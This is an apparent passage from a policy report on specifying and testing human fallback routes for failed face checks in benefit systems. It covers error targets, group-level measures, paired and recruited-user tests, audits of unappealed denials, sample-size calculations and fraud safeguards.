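Nobody can test whether a fallback is "timely" or "accessible" until the operator defines those words with numbers. Suppose a state agency pays a housing benefit of $600 a month through an online portal. On a typical working day, 500 people take its face check: 150 new applicants and 350 existing claimants due for a routine check. The agency expects to decline about 60 of them, 50 legitimate users and 10 impostors. Its written specification might look like this.

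| Item | What the agency commits to |
|---|---|
| Trigger and permitted error | The portal declines anyone whose document or face it cannot match. It may wrongly decline 10% of legitimate users overall and 12.5% in any one group. |
| Interim state | Existing claimants keep their full payment, into the same bank account, for 30 days or until the decision. New applicants get half a payment if the agency misses its time limit. |
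| Notice | A message on screen, followed by a text or letter, gives the step that failed, what will happen to the money, the routes, the time limit and a case number. |
| Routes | The person can try again, phone a member of staff or visit a local office. The last two need no smartphone. |
| Time limit | Staff decide within two working days of hearing from the person. At least 98% of declined legitimate users have their benefit within 30 days. |
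| Reviewer's powers | The reviewer sees the pictures and the reason for the decline, can accept other evidence, and can restore a payment without asking a supervisor. |
| Repair | Within one working day, the agency pays any arrears, corrects every linked record and adds $25 for the person's time, at most once a year and with no claim form. |
| Staffing | Trained staff can decide 80 cases a day, and there is a written plan for days when the face check is down. |
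| Payer | The agency pays for all of this. Its supplier pays the agency $25 for each confirmed wrongful decline above the permitted 10%. |

The permitted error of 10% is demanding but realistic, since the best of the five products that Fatima and colleagues tested wrongly rejected 10.5%. Some official targets are much further from current practice. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets a goal of at most 1% for errors when the state denies or closes a food assistance case. The national rate was 44.5% in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The following year, state rates included 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia, according to the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. A target so far below even Idaho's rate gives managers little help in deciding what to fix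 first.

The phone and office routes address a failure that the White House described in Colorado, where applicants for unemployment benefits needed a smartphone to prove their identity and could not readily turn to a person instead. The flat $25 payment spares people the extra claim form that HMRC required. Limiting it to once a year removes the incentive to spoil a selfie on purpose. At 50 wrongful declines a day, the payments would cost at most $1,250 a day, and the agency could reduce that by buying a better face check.

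### What to measure for each group

The agency then needs measures that correspond to the terms of the burden formula.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who or what a careless count omits |
|---|---|---|
| Declines among legitimate users | Legitimate users declined ÷ legitimate users who started the check | People who gave up before getting a result |
| Completion rate | Declined legitimate users who got their benefit ÷ all declined legitimate users | People who never contacted the fallback |
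| Time to repair | Median and 95th percentile of the days from decline to payment | Cases that are still open |
| Wrong second decisions | Share of legitimate users refused again, and share of impostors approved | Decisions that nobody challenged |
| Uncompensated loss | Money, time and benefit lost, minus what the agency paid back | Costs to relatives and caseworkers |

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of cases end. Suppose 94 of 100 people wait one day and six wait 60 days. The median is one day and the mean is 4.5 days, so a reader could not tell from either that anyone waited two months, but the 95th percentile is 60 days. The White House wanted operators to publish the maximum, which is also 60 days here, but in a large service a single lost file can determine the maximum.

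The agency should choose which groups to compare before it sees any results, or it may report only the comparisons that look good. For a face check, sensible choices include age, disability, skin tone, language and whether the person has a recent phone. Claimants should be free to skip questions about these, and reviewers should not see the answers.

The agency has to run tests to get most of these figures, because its ordinary records do not show which of the people who disappeared after a decline were legitimate.

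### Paired requests and recruited users

In a paired test, the agency gives its reviewers two copies of the same case that differ only in details about the person, such as the name or preferred language. Suppose it sends 400 pairs and the reviewers treat both copies alike in 370 of them. In the other 30, they refuse only the group B copy 22 times and only the group A copy 8 times. If the group made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

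Pairing makes a small test more powerful. If the reviewers also refused both copies in 32 pairs, the refusal rates would be 10% for group A and 13.5% for group B. The same rates in two unrelated sets of 400 cases would not be statistically significant, because differences between the cases could easily explain the gap. But a paired test detects only bias in how reviewers treat a file. It does not show whether people in group B have older phones or understand the letter.

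Recruited users can show this. The GSA study offers part of the design, in which Fatima and colleagues mixed in known fraudulent attempts at random so that suppliers could not do well by approving nearly everyone. But the study ended before the fallback stage. To test the whole path, testers would tell people that the portal had declined them, then record whether they found the phone line, how long they waited, what the reviewer decided and when a test payment arrived. They would count anyone who gave up as a failure.

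Such a test is expensive because most recruits pass the face check. If the portal declines 10% of them, the agency has to recruit 1,000 people to watch 100 use the fallback. It could instead decline recruits at random, with their consent. This gives a larger sample, but the result will probably be too favourable, because people who fail naturally are more likely to have damaged documents or poor cameras, which can also cause trouble in the fallback. The agency could use random declines to compare groups, and follow everyone who fails naturally to see how far the results hold for them.

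Recruits also have less at stake than claimants. They may give up sooner because they don't need the money, or persist longer because somebody is paying them to take part. Interviews with a random sample of real claimants after a decline would help show which effect is larger.

### Switching off the main system

A load test shows what happens when everyone needs the fallback at once. If the agency's face check failed for a whole day, all 500 people would go to staff who can decide 80 cases a day. The other 420 would wait, the last of them for more than five working days. The staffing is generous on a normal day, but after one day's outage the agency would miss its two-day limit for most people.

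The agency could meet the limit by postponing the 350 routine checks, since those claimants are still being paid. That would leave 150 new applicants, and staff could see 80 that day and 70 the next. The plan depends on details that a calculation cannot check, such as whether the portal can tell the two groups apart while the face check is down. It also assumes that few people will phone to ask what is going on.

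A first rehearsal should use made-up cases, so that no claimant loses anything if the plan fails. The agency could then switch off the face check for an hour in a quiet week, with extra staff on hand. Waymo's remote staff faced a real surge in work of this kind during the San Francisco power cut.

### Cases that nobody appealed

Appeals leave most decisions unexamined. In 2024, private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a form of public health cover for older Americans, fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), which summarises an analysis by KFF. The insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all their denials. If every denial had gone to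 appeal, the share reversed could have been anything from 9% to 98%. A fresh review of 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials would estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

American unemployment offices have done something similar for years. The Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes the method. Every week, each state randomly samples three kinds of denial: those based on past earnings, on why the person left their job, and on continuing conditions such as looking for work. The last kind includes denials for suspected identity fraud. Investigators contact the claimant, employers and anyone else with relevant information, then judge whether the denial was right. Each state must sample at least 150 cases of each kind a year, which came to about 24,000 nationwide in the 2023 reporting year. Where the law allows, the state corrects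 the mistakes it finds. The White House budget office has approved the programme until August 2028, according to the Department of Labor.

The audits found that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the past ten years, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a workers' advocacy group's brief that draws on the official data. For denials based on earnings, the 2023 rate was 11.26%, or about 161,000 people, with rates of 25.58% in California and 34.81% in Georgia. The data can also help identify causes. Wrong wage records accounted for 98% of Georgia's errors in this category, so better reports from employers would probably have helped more than better training for the state's reviewers.

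The programme has weaknesses that an operator copying it should try to avoid. Investigators did not complete an interview with the claimant in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the kind of denial, partly because people had moved or gone back to work. They examine only the original reason for the denial, so someone wrongly denied over their earnings might still be ineligible on other grounds. They also don't estimate how much money people lost, though O'Rourke notes that a 1998 pilot suggested the losses could exceed 3% of all regular benefits that states paid.

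The same audits could supply a completion rate. The Department of Labor calculates the share of denials that were wrong, then recalculates it without those already corrected by the agency or on appeal. In a specimen report for an imaginary state, the two rates for earnings denials are 11.55% and 10.55%, which means only about 9% of the mistakes had been corrected by the time of the audit. An operator could sample cases that are already six months old and check how many of the people wrongly denied had since got their money. It could instead sample new cases and leave some of them alone for six months, but it would have to weigh this against the harm of not correcting known mistakes.

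Unlike the unemployment audits, SNAP reviews also check the notice and the timing. In 2023, the decision itself was wrong in 17% of the denials, terminations and suspensions reviewed. The overall error rate was 44.5%, and most of it came from other faults. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reported that 18% of notices were inaccurate, 15% were unclear, and states sent no notice in 7% of cases. An operator should publish these figures separately, since a late letter and a wrongful refusal need different remedies.

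These official programmes have tested the first decision and the notice on a large scale. None measures how many wrongly declined people eventually get what they are owed, what losses remain, or how well the fallback works during an outage. Researchers have run many paired tests on language models, but those generally stop at the first refusal. Some operators may have rehearsed outages or had recruits go through the whole process without publishing the results. It is unclear whether anyone has combined all four tests on one service and reported the results by group.

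### How many people a test needs

To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people required in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two groups with equal rates would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five.

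| Rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2,500 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 1% and 1.25% | 28,000 |

The agency's specification allows 2% of declined legitimate users to be without their benefit after 30 days. To test whether one group's rate is twice that, the agency needs about 1,140 declined people in each group. If it relied on natural declines and 10% of people were declined, it would have to recruit 11,400 people per group to find that many. Checking the 12.5% limit on declines takes 2,500 people per group, more than four times as many as the GSA study had in its darkest skin-tone category.

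The last row corresponds to the overall and group limits on face-matching errors from Temoshok and colleagues. A supplier that has tested a few hundred people from each group cannot show that it meets the group limit, even if it finds no errors. If the true failure rate were 1%, a test of 300 people would still produce no failures about 5% of the time, so a test with no failures rules out rates well above 1% but not 1% itself.

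Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. In 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Fatima and colleagues widened the margin around each product's average to keep the chance of any false alarm across all the groups to about 5%. The wider margin also makes the test more likely to miss a real difference.

The unemployment audits are large enough to identify a state with problems as serious as Georgia's, but too small to compare several groups of claimants within a state. In the specimen report, 128 completed cases give a rate of 11.55%, plus or minus about 6 points, and splitting them into five groups would leave about 26 in each. Nationally, investigators complete about 7,500 cases of each kind a year, which could support comparisons between large groups such as men and women. The published tables listed in the Department of Labor's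 *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* break results down by state, cause, responsible party and type of denial, but not by claimant group.

### Groups too small to compare

An agency may have only 20 claimants a year who are deaf and fail the face check. Auditors often leave out such small groups or merge them into "other", which can hide a serious failure. Suppose eight of the 20 deaf claimants complete the fallback, along with 171 of 180 people in other small groups. The merged completion rate is 89.5%, although 12 of the 20 deaf claimants never got their money.

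A statistical model can get more information from small samples. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 people. In general, regression can estimate results for a small group, such as older deaf women, based partly on results for older people, deaf people and women. This works less well if the group has a problem that none of the larger groups share, such as video-call captions that fail only on the large-text setting.

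The agency can also test for problems without estimating a rate. If an obstacle stops one deaf claimant in five, there is a 96% chance that it will stop at least one of 15 deaf claimants in a trial. Fifteen people are too few to compare completion rates, but a single person who cannot use the phone line is reason enough to fix it. For the smallest groups, the specification could require staff to investigate every failure and contact every person who drops out. The agency could also recruit extra people from these groups, or pool its results over several years and with other agencies that use the same software.

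### Keeping the easier route secure

Impostors will use whichever route is easiest, so a fallback that approved everybody would make the face check pointless. The agency can set a limit on fraud and then choose the least burdensome design that stays within it.

Suppose the ceiling on fraud is $50,000 a month and the portal wrongly declines 1,050 people a month. Requiring an office visit would limit fraud to $10,000 but take legitimate users four hours each, or 4,200 hours in all. A 45-minute phone call with a trained reviewer would allow $40,000 of fraud and take them about 790 hours in all. Restoring payments on request would take each person five minutes but allow $400,000 of fraud. The agency should choose the phone call. The office visit would prevent another $30,000 of fraud but take more than 3,400 additional hours of honest people's time, saving about $9 per extra hour.

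Fraud losses can change quickly once criminals discover a weak route, so the agency has to keep measuring them. Temoshok and colleagues recommend regular independent tests in which specialists attack the system, and require every route to give comparable assurance overall. The routes can use different steps. For example, a phone reviewer might check an applicant's answers against wage records and call back on a number the agency has held for years.

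Many safeguards place little or no burden on honest users. While a case is open, the agency can keep paying into the old bank account, which limits what an impostor can gain. After a claimant passes a check, it can write to the address on record and explain how to dispute the result, as Temoshok and colleagues require, so that a victim of identity theft finds out. Their standard also requires controls against dishonest staff. The agency could have a second person recheck a random sample of approvals without making claimants wait.

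Background checks also save people effort, but they can bring back the unfairness that the fallback is meant to correct. If a phone number has recently moved to a new device, a thief may have taken it, or its owner may have replaced a broken phone or fled a violent partner. The move is a reason for the reviewer to ask another question rather than refuse. When a reviewer handles someone who failed an automated fraud check, Temoshok and colleagues require the service to give the reviewer a summary of what the check found.

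The specification is open to fraud because it gives new applicants half a payment if the agency misses its time limit. A criminal group could submit thousands of false claims to slow the queue and then collect $300 on each. The agency could suspend automatic payments during an obvious attack, but honest applicants would then lose their protection when the queue was longest. A better option is to give staff a quick way to release the money to anyone whose employer or landlord confirms their identity.

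Delaying everyone is a poor way to catch a few fraudulent claims. In April 2025, the Social Security Administration began holding some benefit claims made by phone for three days while software checked them for fraud. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), this slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. Out of more than 110,000 phone claims, the software found two that were very likely to be fraudulent. If all of those claims had waited three days, the hold would have caused about 165,000 days of delay per probable fraud. It may have deterred other fraud, but the agency dropped it in May.

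Separate checks on requests to change bank details may have been more useful. Between late March and late April, they flagged about 20,000 Social Security numbers, and the agency estimated that they saved $19.9 million. Up to 72% of the people affected did not try again, which the agency's spokesperson called "a strong indicator" of fraud, but Nextgov/FCW pointed out that some could have been real customers who gave up. *DOGE said 40% of the Social Security Administration's calls were 'fraudulent.'* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had made the opposite inference about stopped payments, saying that "whoever screams is the one stealing". Under these two views, an honest person would look guilty whether or not they complained.

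The agency could have settled the question with a random sample. If 72% of the 20,000 did not try again, staff could have contacted 300 of those roughly 14,400 people, using the contact details already on file, and asked whether they had made the request. If all 300 had replied, the agency could have estimated the share of honest customers to within six percentage points. Staff could also have helped the honest customers they reached to change their bank details.
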